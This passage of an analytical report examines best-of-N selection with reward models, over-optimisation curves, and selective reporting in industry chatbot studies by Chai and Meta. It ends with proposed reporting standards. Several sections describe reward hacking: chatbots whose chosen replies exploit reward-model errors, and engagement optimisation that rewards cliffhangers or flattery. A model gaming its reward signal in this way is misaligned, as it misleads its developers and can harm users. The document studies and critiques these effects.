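Comparisons can differ in value as training data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes experiments that paired the best of N replies with either a random reply or the worst one. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller set took twice as much computation to generate, so the method is useful mainly when labels are scarce. A chart of accuracy against the number of pairs would show the same accuracy at both sizes, because it leaves out N.

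Khalaf and colleagues found a less regular relationship in an experiment closer to practice. They used a reward model built on human preferences as the gold standard and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with four random seeds each. They made a quarter of the labels wrong in half of the data sets. Each proxy scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in gold reward was clearer with noisy labels and with less data. But choosing with some proxies lowered the gold reward from the first extra reply, and choosing with a few others lowered it or left it flat at first and raised it only at large N. The researchers suggest that a proxy's errors may appear earlier when it is trained on more data. The law R = d(α − βd) can describe an immediate decline only if α is zero or negative, and it cannot describe a late recovery with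 a positive β.

### Tests with an answer key

A maths problem has a right answer, so researchers can measure over-optimisation without any gold model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generated about 20,000 answers per question with several chatbots and let four reward models choose the best of 8,192. GSM8K contains school maths, the part of MMLU they used contains college maths and chemistry, and MATH contains harder maths problems. These are the percentage changes in accuracy for one of the chatbots, Mistral-7B, compared with a single answer:

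| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | −12.1 | −1.7 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM | 2B | +22.5 | +12.7 | +47.5 |
| Llama-RM | 3B | +58.3 | +37.4 | +133.1 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | +63.7 | +22.2 | +102.1 |

With the OASST reward model, accuracy fell in 9 of the 11 combinations of chatbot and benchmark, and by more than two standard errors in five of them. With the other three reward models, accuracy rose in all 33 combinations. The results at N = 8,192 don't show whether accuracy was higher at some smaller N, but using these three models to choose from that many samples did no net harm.

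Huang and colleagues also proved a guarantee that explains the trade-off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chosen reply falls short of a good reference reply by no more than about

c/N + ε√N,

where c depends on how rarely the chatbot writes good replies and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary replies. The first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good reply. The second grows because it is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. The sum is smallest at N = (2c/ε)^(2/3). Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth therefore makes room for only four times as many drafts. This is a bound for the worst case, and real reward models can do much better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a bound with the same two opposing parts for win rates.

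Accuracy can fall sharply well before the number of answers reaches the thousands. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used the OASST reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a Llama chatbot with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They chose OASST because it did better on GSM8K than two reward models of similar or smaller size from Skywork's 2025 series. Accuracy also rose and then fell with the Skywork models, which had trained on 26 million curated pairs, so a large, clean data set did not prevent over-optimisation in these small reward models.

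### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can try to remove the errors that selection exploits, or avoid replies whose scores they don't trust. An ensemble does the first by combining several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores. If each of k models has errors of variance b, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

b(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, 60% of the variance remains, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Models trained on the same labels also share any bias in those labels, such as a preference for cliffhangers. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 study, which Huang and colleagues cite, that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

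Pessimistic selection lowers the score of a reply when the reward model's judgment of it looks uncertain. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts unusual answers badly, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward score. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 answers, in per cent:

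| Benchmark | Reward score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. It worked on the other two benchmarks even though the small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. But on those two benchmarks, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most typical answer worked best (last column). The typical answer is often correct when a question has one right answer, but in a companion chat it may just be the dullest reply.

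Huang and colleagues developed a different pessimistic method, which picks a reply at random but favors higher-scoring ones, up to a limit. They proved that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. With Mistral-7B and the weak OASST reward model, it turned a 12.1% loss of accuracy on GSM8K into a 4.2% gain. With ArmoRM, the strongest reward model on that benchmark, it reduced the gain from 63.7% to 53.2%. Guarding against a poor reward model can therefore reduce the benefit of a good one. In most other cases, the two methods performed about equally well.

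Deciding how cautious to be remains difficult. Khalaf and colleagues tune the number of drafts, or the degree of randomness in the choice, to the point where the gold reward peaks, but this requires gold scores for a sample of replies. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping test that needs only the proxy scores, but they designed it for tasks where right and wrong answers form separate groups of scores, so it is hard to apply to casual conversation.

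### More samples during training

Companies also generate several replies per prompt when they retrain a chatbot, and there extra replies stopped helping much sooner. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a chatbot with 9 billion parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 replies per prompt, keeping the number of training steps the same. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 replies, and they recommend 4 or 8. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the score dropped significantly at 16.

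The gains were small even at the recommended setting. With 4 replies per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3. Using the reward model to choose among finished answers improved reasoning results much more than training did. More training prompts also added little after the early stage, although the reward kept rising.

Later work suggests the plateau depends partly on how developers use the samples. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies without reinforcement learning. Developers usually pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. When the researchers raised the number of replies per prompt from 5 to 200 with this method, the chatbots did not improve steadily, and a Llama chatbot already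 trained to follow instructions got worse.

The rejected reply caused the problem. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 is on average 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 5 is only 1.2 below. Training on pairs with such low-scoring rejected replies gave the lowest training loss but not the best chatbots, which suggests overfitting. The researchers then paired the best reply from the whole pool with the worst of only five, and the chatbots improved with larger pools, up to a point. An AI judge compared the chatbots in all of these experiments.

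Adding more prompts can also hurt performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered final performance, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

The peak also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train chatbots of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the chatbots moved further from the original model, their win rates rose and then fell. Those allowed to move furthest often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest chatbots were less prone to the decline. Among chatbots of the same size, accuracy at ranking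 pairs of replies was almost unrelated to the quality of their own summaries.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning follows a slightly different law, R = d(α − β ln d), and needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. In their setting, a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, helped no more than stopping training early. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing so k times during training would increase the final reward by βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same each time, but they did not test this.

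### The industry's best reply

A company that selects among drafts can argue that these experiments support its method. It uses a small N, it can use a larger reward model if over-optimisation becomes a problem, and the experiments judged quality with a gold model, not people.

The argument about small N is strong for Chai's own metric, because conversation length was still rising at 16 drafts and no simulation can refute that. But a small N protects only against rare errors. If a reward model goes wrong in the top 5% of its scores, a pool of 16 drafts contains such a reply 56% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues created an error of that size among 60,000 summaries of one post, and at around 50 drafts plain best-of-N began to do about 10% worse than a tuned, more cautious choice. A live test would normally reveal an error this common, unless the metric has the same flaw. For example, cliffhangers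 lengthen conversations whether or not users like them. The argument also does not cover companies that retrain their chatbots, as Meta found with V12.

Larger reward models delayed the peak in the controlled study, where β decreased smoothly with size. If α stays the same and β halves, the peak moves to twice the d and four times the KL divergence. A peak at 16 drafts would move to about 4,200, but the peak reward would only double. The answer-key tests also suggest that larger reward models delay the peak, but those models differed in training data and design as well, and the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one on MATH by a wide margin. Chai's production reward models of 2023 were all much smaller than OASST, so Chai was relying on small N rather than size.

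The objection to gold models is correct. The right answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model gave the pothole a higher score, so some of what the study counts as improvement would look like decline to a person. The exact values of α and β therefore don't transfer to a product. But the results for a real product could also be worse than the simulated ones. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy would agree with the gold model more than with people, and the real peak would come earlier than the simulated one. The study's labels were also free of noise, unlike any company's. The same rise and fall appeared in the maths tests, which used no gold model.

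There is little direct evidence from people. Human judges still preferred WebGPT's best answer out of 64, which suggests that 3 nats of selection with a decent reward model can still work on factual questions. Published live tests of companion chat have used at most 16 drafts.

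## Selective reporting

A company that runs hundreds of tests chooses which ones outsiders read about. Even if every published number is correct, the overall picture can mislead, because readers take a result as typical when it may be the best of many. Some signs of selective reporting are visible in a document, such as a headline figure that appears in none of its tables. Outsiders can only suspect other selective reporting, especially the omission of tests that the company ran.

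Chai's published results show how much such choices can matter. In each row of this table, the company could have reported either figure truthfully:

| What the company chooses | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Which test of the same reward model | +28% MCL | +37% MCL |
| Which metric for the regeneration label | +3.6% MCL | +24.7% retention |
| Which baseline for Pygmalion with a reward model | +33% over Pygmalion alone | +54% over Chai's own chatbot |
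| Which range of the regeneration data curve | +0.4 points from 1.5 to 3 million rows | +7.0 points from 3 to 6 million rows |

Chai published enough data for readers to calculate both columns. If it had published only the right-hand column, readers could not have known what the left-hand one showed. A company also chooses when a test ends, and if it stops as soon as the lead looks good, readers can't tell the final figure from one produced by a fixed-length test.

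### The 70% in Chai's abstract

Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that A/B tests on "groups of 10,000 new daily chatbot users" show an increase in mean conversation length (MCL) of up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The two figures come from different tests.

Only the 30-day test fits the abstract's description of the users. The reward model that raised retention by 30.3% in that test raised MCL by 16.8%, and no label raised MCL by more than 23.6%. The shorter tests produced larger lifts in MCL, but they mixed new and existing users. The largest lift in the paper's tables is 50.87%. The text also gives a figure of 54.33%, but that includes the benefit of switching to the Pygmalion chatbot.

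The 70% probably comes from the chart for the number of drafts, which shows lifts over a chatbot without a reward model. The paper doesn't print the chart's values, but it does report that going from 4 drafts to 16 raised MCL by 13.62%. If 4 drafts already gave a lift of 50%, as at the top of the data curve, 16 drafts would give

1.50 × 1.1362 − 1 = 70%.

If this reconstruction is right, the 70% is a real result for a chatbot that chooses among 16 drafts. The researchers used 4 drafts in their later experiments, including the retention test.

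The main text defines MCL as an average over all conversations, and only the appendix limits it to those of at most 100 messages. Irvine and colleagues do not specify which definition the abstract uses, and a lift calculated without the limit could be very different. They compare the long chats to a power law with a slope of −1.8. Taken literally, that distribution has no finite average, so the measured average would keep rising as more data came in.

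The word "translates" may mislead readers more than the 70% figure does. Taken literally, the abstract implies about 0.4 points of retention for each point of MCL, but the ratio was 1.8 in the test that produced the 30.3% figure.

### Other gaps in the Chai documents

The current version of the paper is unfinished. The letter X stands in for the error on the 13.62% gain, the benefit of a stricter continuation label and the number of rows used in later experiments. The text still contains a note to add a hypothesis and a conclusion, and one table appears twice. The missing error matters most, because readers need it to judge whether the sampling curve is straight. Only the first version gives the errors on both doublings.

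The blog post and the paper also disagree about the data:

| | Chai's blog post | Current paper |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest training set | About 10,000 rows | 62,000 rows |
| Largest training set | About 60 million rows | 24 million rows |
| Whole collection | 170 million rows | 50 million rows |

The blog's range covers 3.8 tenfold increases and the paper's covers 2.6. The first version of the paper includes results up to 48 million rows, so the blog's upper figure may be loosely rounded. If Chai Research did test 10,000 rows, the result would be valuable, because the fitted line predicts that such a reward model would shorten conversations.

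In the blog post, Chai Research does disclose two disappointing results, but it gives no numbers for either. It reports "no benefit" from reward models as large as GPT-J 6B and no significant improvement from combining several reward models. The largest reward model in the paper has 1.5 billion parameters.

The retention results have a more serious gap. Chai's rule was to run a 30-day retention test on any reward model that set a new MCL record. Irvine and colleagues report no such test for the model with the 50.87% lift, the largest they tabulate. Outsiders can't tell whether Chai skipped the test or ran it without publishing the outcome. A result would have helped show whether a reward model that greatly lengthens conversations also brings more users back.

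The paper also reports many weak results that a company interested only in publicity would have left out. A reward model built on RoBERTa, another language model, changed MCL by only 0.84 ± 1.02%, and the longest context window and the four-star label did no better. Most importantly, the paper includes the table that lists the 16.8% beside the 30.3%, which lets outsiders see that the abstract combines two tests. The authors also say they released the 50 million rows, so other researchers could retrain the reward models, though only Chai could repeat the live tests.

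### What Meta publishes and withholds

Nie and colleagues are more open about failure in Meta's report on its character chatbots. They give the breadth and depth lifts, with intervals, for all eight launched versions, including the failed V12. They also show that one coding score fell from 65.2% in V2 to 55.8% in V14.

The paper does not report absolute levels of engagement. Its chart of cumulative growth starts at 1, and it gives no user numbers. V14's breadth lift of 8.8% could therefore mean a rise from 10% of days to 10.9%, or from 50% to 54.4%. The paper defines depth only as an "aggregate engagement measure", although an appendix gives a user's "total sends" as an example. It does warn that the cumulative growth is "not entirely attributable to model updates", so the chart does not isolate the effect of better reward models.

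The abstract also features the more flattering of two measurements. It reports that the share of replies violating a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. That figure covers V2 to V8, in chats with internal users and experts. On a broader set of prompts, which the team followed up to V15, the share fell only from about 27% to 16%. The report includes both results.

Readers cannot find out how many candidates failed before launch. Nie and colleagues write that they run A/B tests for every model update and every "promising training recipe change". They describe two comparisons of training recipes, and both showed gains. The list of launched versions is complete, but many other candidates may have lost a live test and never launched.

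### Twenty useless variants

Suppose a company tests twenty changes to a reward model, none of which affects retention, and publishes only the best result. Each test has a separate control group and a standard error of 4.5 points, as in Chai's retention test. Although the true lift is zero every time, about a third of the measured lifts would differ from zero by more than 4.5 points.

The best of N such results averages E_N standard errors above zero, where E_N is the same quantity that describes the best of N drafts. Here the company is selecting noise instead of quality:

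| Useless variants tested | Average lift of the best one | Chance of at least one significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 12% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 40% |
| 100 | 11.3% | 92% |

The published test would have random assignment, thousands of users and a correctly calculated error, so nothing in it would look wrong. But if the company repeated the test, the expected lift would be zero.

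This kind of selection can't explain Chai's main result, because a useless reward model would produce a 30.3% retention lift only about once in 100 billion tests.

The shape of a curve is much easier to get by selection. The flattening curve in the earlier example gains 11 points from one tenfold increase in data and only 6 from the next. With an error of 1.4 points on each lift, the two measured gains will be within 2 points of each other about one time in six. A company that measured five such curves, perhaps with five different labels, would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one that looks straight. If it published only that one, the improvement would look log-linear to outsiders.

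### False discoveries in commercial A/B tests

Variants with no effect are common in practice. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. As a result, 18% to 25% of the findings that were significant at the 5% level were false, as were 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level.

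Checking many metrics makes this worse if the team corrects too leniently for multiple comparisons. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) points out that when 70% of effects are zero, the extra findings that lenient corrections let through are more often false than those that pass stricter corrections.

Many experimenters also seem to stop a test when the result looks good. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, a working paper by Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), estimates that about 73% of experimenters ended a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In the affected tests, this raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. Most of the false discoveries would therefore have occurred anyway, because so many of the ideas didn't work. The paper also estimates that a company forgoes an expected 1.95% of lift with each false discovery, assuming it stops looking for a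 better idea once it believes it has one.

These experiments were website tests, so the rates may not apply to reward models. They are most relevant to small gains, such as V9's depth lift of 1.38%, whose interval includes zero.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Something similar to the twenty-variant example happened on Arena, the public site where people compare chatbots. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many models privately and publish only the score they liked. In early 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

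To measure the role of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

A company's variants usually differ in quality, and choosing a better one is a real improvement if the company releases it. For example, two versions of a larger model from the same researchers scored 1,097 and 1,059. Selection still inflates the winner's score, because the highest-scoring variant has usually benefited from chance as well as quality.

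The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Meta's private scores are not public, so the simulation can't show how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

### Choosing a curve

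Researchers who fit scaling laws have further choices to make, and often don't report them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling:

| What the paper provides | Papers |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or trained models | 17 |

Most of the papers did not meaningfully validate their law. According to the survey, the over-optimisation study by Gao and colleagues validated its law but did not specify how it fitted the curve.

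Li and colleagues also refitted several data sets to see which choices matter. In one case, they estimated how many tokens of text a language model should train on per parameter, and the answer depended largely on the range of ratios they included. For very large models, the fitted law put the best ratio below 18 when they used only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they used only models trained on at least 22.

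Even with a fixed range, many curves can fit the same points. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published data sets and searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. A researcher who reports only one of these curves has chosen among them, perhaps without noticing. The laws in that study have five adjustable numbers. Chai's line has fewer, which leaves less room for this ambiguity, but Chai also had to choose a straight line over other formulas.

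Straight lines may be less common than publications suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined data on how well a language model's training loss predicts its performance on particular tasks, and found that a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. If a company tracked five independent metrics, each with a 39% chance of a close linear fit, it would find at least one such fit 92% of the time.

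### An honest error that outsiders could check

The best-known scaling law, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, contained an error unrelated to selective reporting. The study examined how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text, and it gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one key exponent. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, while the Chinchilla study probably had fewer than 500.

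The fitting software had stopped too early because the Chinchilla team averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one gives about 20, which matches the study's other two methods and the model the team built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the key results withstand sizable changes to the data. The study's practical advice was therefore sound, though it overstated its precision. Chai's implausibly small errors in the Pygmalion test probably also came from a software setting.

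Besiroglu and colleagues found the mistake by reconstructing about 240 of the training runs from the original chart, which was possible because it was a vector graphic, a format that stores the position of every point. Sun and Xiao (2026) have since automated the process and reproduced the correction in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. If Chai's sampling chart is also a vector graphic, someone could recover its unprinted values and determine where the 70% comes from.

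### What medicine has learned about company funding

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed comparisons of company-funded medical studies with others for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference.

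Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund trials of treatments they already expect to work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results about 17% less often than in other studies. Chai's paper has the same kind of mismatch between its abstract and its tables.

Company-funded studies do not always measure larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller effects in industry-sponsored animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Still, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry funding, but that difference falls just short of statistical significance. This is a reason for readers of company reports to trust the tables more than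 the abstract.

### Innocent explanations

Most of these gaps have ordinary explanations. Absolute engagement figures are commercially sensitive because rivals could use them to estimate a product's size and growth. Abstracts are short, and researchers usually lead with their largest number. The leftover placeholders in Chai's paper suggest haste. Someone trying to hide weak results would probably have tidied the text and removed the table that contradicts the abstract, so carelessness is a more likely explanation for the 70% figure than deceit.

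But an innocent reason for omitting results doesn't help a reader interpret the published one. In the twenty-variant example, the best result averages 8.4% whether the company hid the other nineteen, ran out of space or never wrote them up. To correct for selection, readers need to know how many tests the company ran and how it chose which to publish.

Page limits and secrecy also justify fewer omissions than they seem to. Blog posts have no page limits, and appendices rarely do. Secrecy may justify withholding the number of users, but a rival would learn very little from knowing that a company had run forty tests and published six.

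## What a credible industry report should contain

How much evidence a company should publish depends on what it claims. "This change helped our users" needs much less support than "gains are log-linear", and "gains will continue" needs the most.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

One sound A/B test is enough to show that a change helped. The company should name its main metric before the test starts, keep everything else the same for both groups, and find a difference too large to be likely by chance. If it picked the winner from many candidates, it should repeat the test on new users.

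To show that gains are log-linear in data, a company has to test many training set sizes at once. It should draw every training set at random from the same pool, train the same reward model on each in the same way, and run all the models against one control group over the same days. Using the same days removes seasonal differences. Sharing a control group means the test needs fewer users, because noise in that group affects every lift equally and cancels out when the company compares gains. In the earlier example with 1, 10 and 100 million rows, separate tests gave the difference between the two gains a standard error of 3.4 points. One test with groups of the same size would reduce it to about 2.4.

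That is still too high to tell gains of 11 and 11 points from gains of 11 and 6. An 80% chance of detecting the bend requires an error of about 1.8 points, which takes roughly 37,000 independent sessions per group instead of 20,000. If one user's sessions are as similar to each other as the earlier example assumed, each group needs 70,000. Three groups and a control group would then need 280,000 sessions, about half the conversations that Chai counted on a single day in October 2022.

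The company should then fit several formulas to the results, including one with a ceiling, and publish the forecast from each. If the formulas fit about equally well, the company should claim only that gains kept rising over the tested range.

A report that claims gains will continue should publish a forecast before the next training run, including the range of results that would count as success. Before training on 240 million rows, Chai could have predicted publicly that the new reward model would beat the 24-million-row model by 11.4 points. Allowing for an error of 0.95 in the slope and 1.4 in the new measurement, the result should fall between 8.1 and 14.7 points. The curve with a ceiling that also fits Chai's data predicts a gain of 2.5 points, so if it were correct, the result would almost certainly fall below that range. The square-root law predicts 10.0 points, which is within the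 range, so a successful forecast would show that the gains had continued for another tenfold increase in data, but not that they were exactly log-linear.

### What to report

Each item in this list prevents a particular error:

| What the report should contain | Error it prevents | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated plan, fixed before the test | Choosing the metric, end date or formula after seeing the results | All |
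| Every group and every test in the series | Mistaking the luckiest result for a typical one | All |
| Starting levels and the number of users per group | Mistaking a large lift for a large effect, or missing a faulty split | All |
| Errors calculated from each user's totals | Margins that are too narrow | All live tests |
| Long-run retention and well-being | Counting flattery or compulsive use as success | Any claim that users benefit |
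| The same delay in every group | Blaming the choice of replies for the effect of slowness, or the reverse | Sampling |
| Human or gold scores at several N, some beyond the N in use | Missing the point where higher reward scores stop meaning better replies | Sampling |
| Released data or access for outsiders | Mistakes and omissions that no reader could detect | Any claim outsiders rely on |

A plan also establishes a company's own rules. Nie and colleagues write that Meta's win rates should stay below 65%, but elsewhere they write that its method keeps them below 70%. Version V14's win rate was 68.1%, which is above the first limit but below the second.

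Not every experiment needs an analysis plan. David Mellor of the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes research transparency, writes in the post *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers* (2026) that a plan may matter when researchers test hypotheses they have already specified, but may be irrelevant to unplanned work. Chai's early trials of different labels were unplanned exploration of this kind, but the log-linear claim is a hypothesis that Chai could have specified and then tested.

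Well-being is harder to measure than retention, but a company could start with a short survey. A month later, it could ask a random sample from each group whether they feel better or worse for using the chatbot and whether they use it more than they want to. With 1,600 answers per group, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. The company should also report how many people answered, because those who left may be the ones the chatbot harmed. Detecting rare harms requires larger groups. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI estimated for possible signs of psychosis or mania, detecting a doubling would take about 34,000 users per group.

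A company can measure the effect of a larger N than it uses without a live test, so users don't have to wait for extra drafts. For example, a company that shows users the best of 16 drafts could generate 256 drafts for a sample of messages and ask annotators to compare the best of 16 with the best of 256. If annotators preferred the best of 256 only 47% of the time, about 2,200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the decline. At two minutes each, they would take about 73 hours. Annotators can disagree with users about what is engaging, so their scores should supplement the live results.

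### What existing standards require

CONSORT is a widely used standard for reporting randomised trials in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2010 version with a 30-item checklist. A trial report must give the registration date and say where readers can find the protocol and the analysis plan. It must explain any important changes made after the trial began, interim analyses and rules for stopping. It must give the number of people assigned and analysed in each group, and all harms. For outcomes with two possible values, such as whether a user stayed, it must give both the absolute and the relative effect. If Chai had followed this last requirement, readers would know how many extra users its 30.3% lift in retention represented.

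CONSORT focuses on trials with two groups, but a scaling curve needs many groups. Separate extensions for trials with several groups, early dose-finding trials, and surrogate outcomes partly fill this gap. A surrogate outcome stands in for the outcome that matters, as conversation length does for retention.

A more basic limit is that CONSORT governs how trials are reported, not how good they are, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade them. A company could complete all 30 items and still have tested the wrong metric for 12 hours. CONSORT also depends largely on journals to apply it, and a company that posts a preprint or a blog entry has no journal editor checking its report. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials. It found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT, although it could not prove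 that endorsement was the cause.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a 32-item checklist for machine-learning research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Researchers must define the population that the claim covers, say when they collected each data set, explain which samples they excluded and describe all the models they trained. The dates matter for a data curve because they would show whether the larger training sets were also newer.

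But Kapoor and colleagues explicitly exclude both research on machine-learning methods and the predictive models that companies use in their products. They have sensible reasons for excluding product models. A company's findings need to hold only inside the company, it usually just has to choose the best of several models, and it can often soon see whether its predictions came true. These reasons apply when Chai chooses its next reward model, but not when it publishes a general relationship, because outsiders can't see the later results. Companies that publish scaling laws should therefore follow the relevant parts of REFORMS, even though the checklist was not meant for them.

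The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines are policies that journals can choose from. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which took effect in 2025. It covers seven practices, including registration, analysis plans, data and code. A journal can require authors to disclose whether they followed a practice, to share and cite the result, or to have an independent party certify it. The 2025 version also adds a check that most company reports lack, called results transparency, in which an independent party compares the registration, protocol and analysis plan with the final report to see whether the researchers reported selectively.

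TOP is optional and allows exceptions. Its new wording refers to researchers and studies instead of journals, so that funders and preprint servers can adopt it too. In May 2026 Mellor announced detailed guidance for journals and said guidance for funders was coming. A preprint server could ask every author to state in one sentence whether a dated plan exists, which would force companies without a plan to say so.

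Advertising law is the only one of these standards that binds companies directly. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, an advertiser that claims a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests prove", must have that level of proof.

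The FTC has applied this rule to AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put the accuracy on general text at 53%. Its order bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. In a case announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had claimed to train its face-recognition software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants of those images. A company may therefore need evidence for a claim about the size of its training set. Chai at least disclosed that one conversation supplies many of its rows.

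In December 2025 the agency also set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. That dispute was about what users might do with the tool, so setting aside the order did not remove the duty to substantiate advertising.

Substantiation law, which requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, fits scaling claims badly for two reasons. First, it covers marketing to customers, whereas companies mostly present scaling laws to researchers, recruits and investors. Second, it generally doesn't require advertisers to publish their evidence, so a company can be punished for having no tests, but readers get no way to check the tests that exist.

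### Four papers against the list

The table applies the list to four papers: Irvine and colleagues on Chai's chatbot, Han and colleagues on love reactions to Meta AI, Nie and colleagues on Meta's character chatbots, and Gao and colleagues on OpenAI's simulation. It adds a row for the comparison of curves and the advance forecast.

| | Chai | Meta AI | Meta's characters | OpenAI's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
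| Plan fixed beforehand | Some standing rules, no dated plan | None published | Standard metrics and seven-day window, no dated plan | Formula fixed before the final test |
| All groups reported | Many weak results, but gaps in retention tests | All three versions | All launches, not all candidates | Two excluded models disclosed |
| Starting levels and group sizes | Minimum sizes only | Starting rate and prompts, not users | Neither | Sample sizes and score scale given |
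| Errors by user | Apparently not for conversation length | No | Yes | No users |
| Long-run and well-being outcomes | 30-day retention, no well-being | Neither | Neither | No users |
| Equal delay | Effect of delay measured, but no delay given for each group | Not reported | Not reported | Not relevant |
| Human or gold scores at several N | No | No | No | Gold scores up to N = 60,000, no human scores |
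| Rival curves and a forecast | No | No scaling law claimed | No scaling law claimed | Both |
| Data or outside access | Training data, not test results | None | None | None |

Adding up the rows to rank the papers would be a mistake, because each paper should be judged on whether it meets the items that its own claims require. Grant and colleagues describe a separate project that turned the earlier TOP guidelines into a single score for each journal, even though the right standards depend on the type of study, and the score also proved unreliable.

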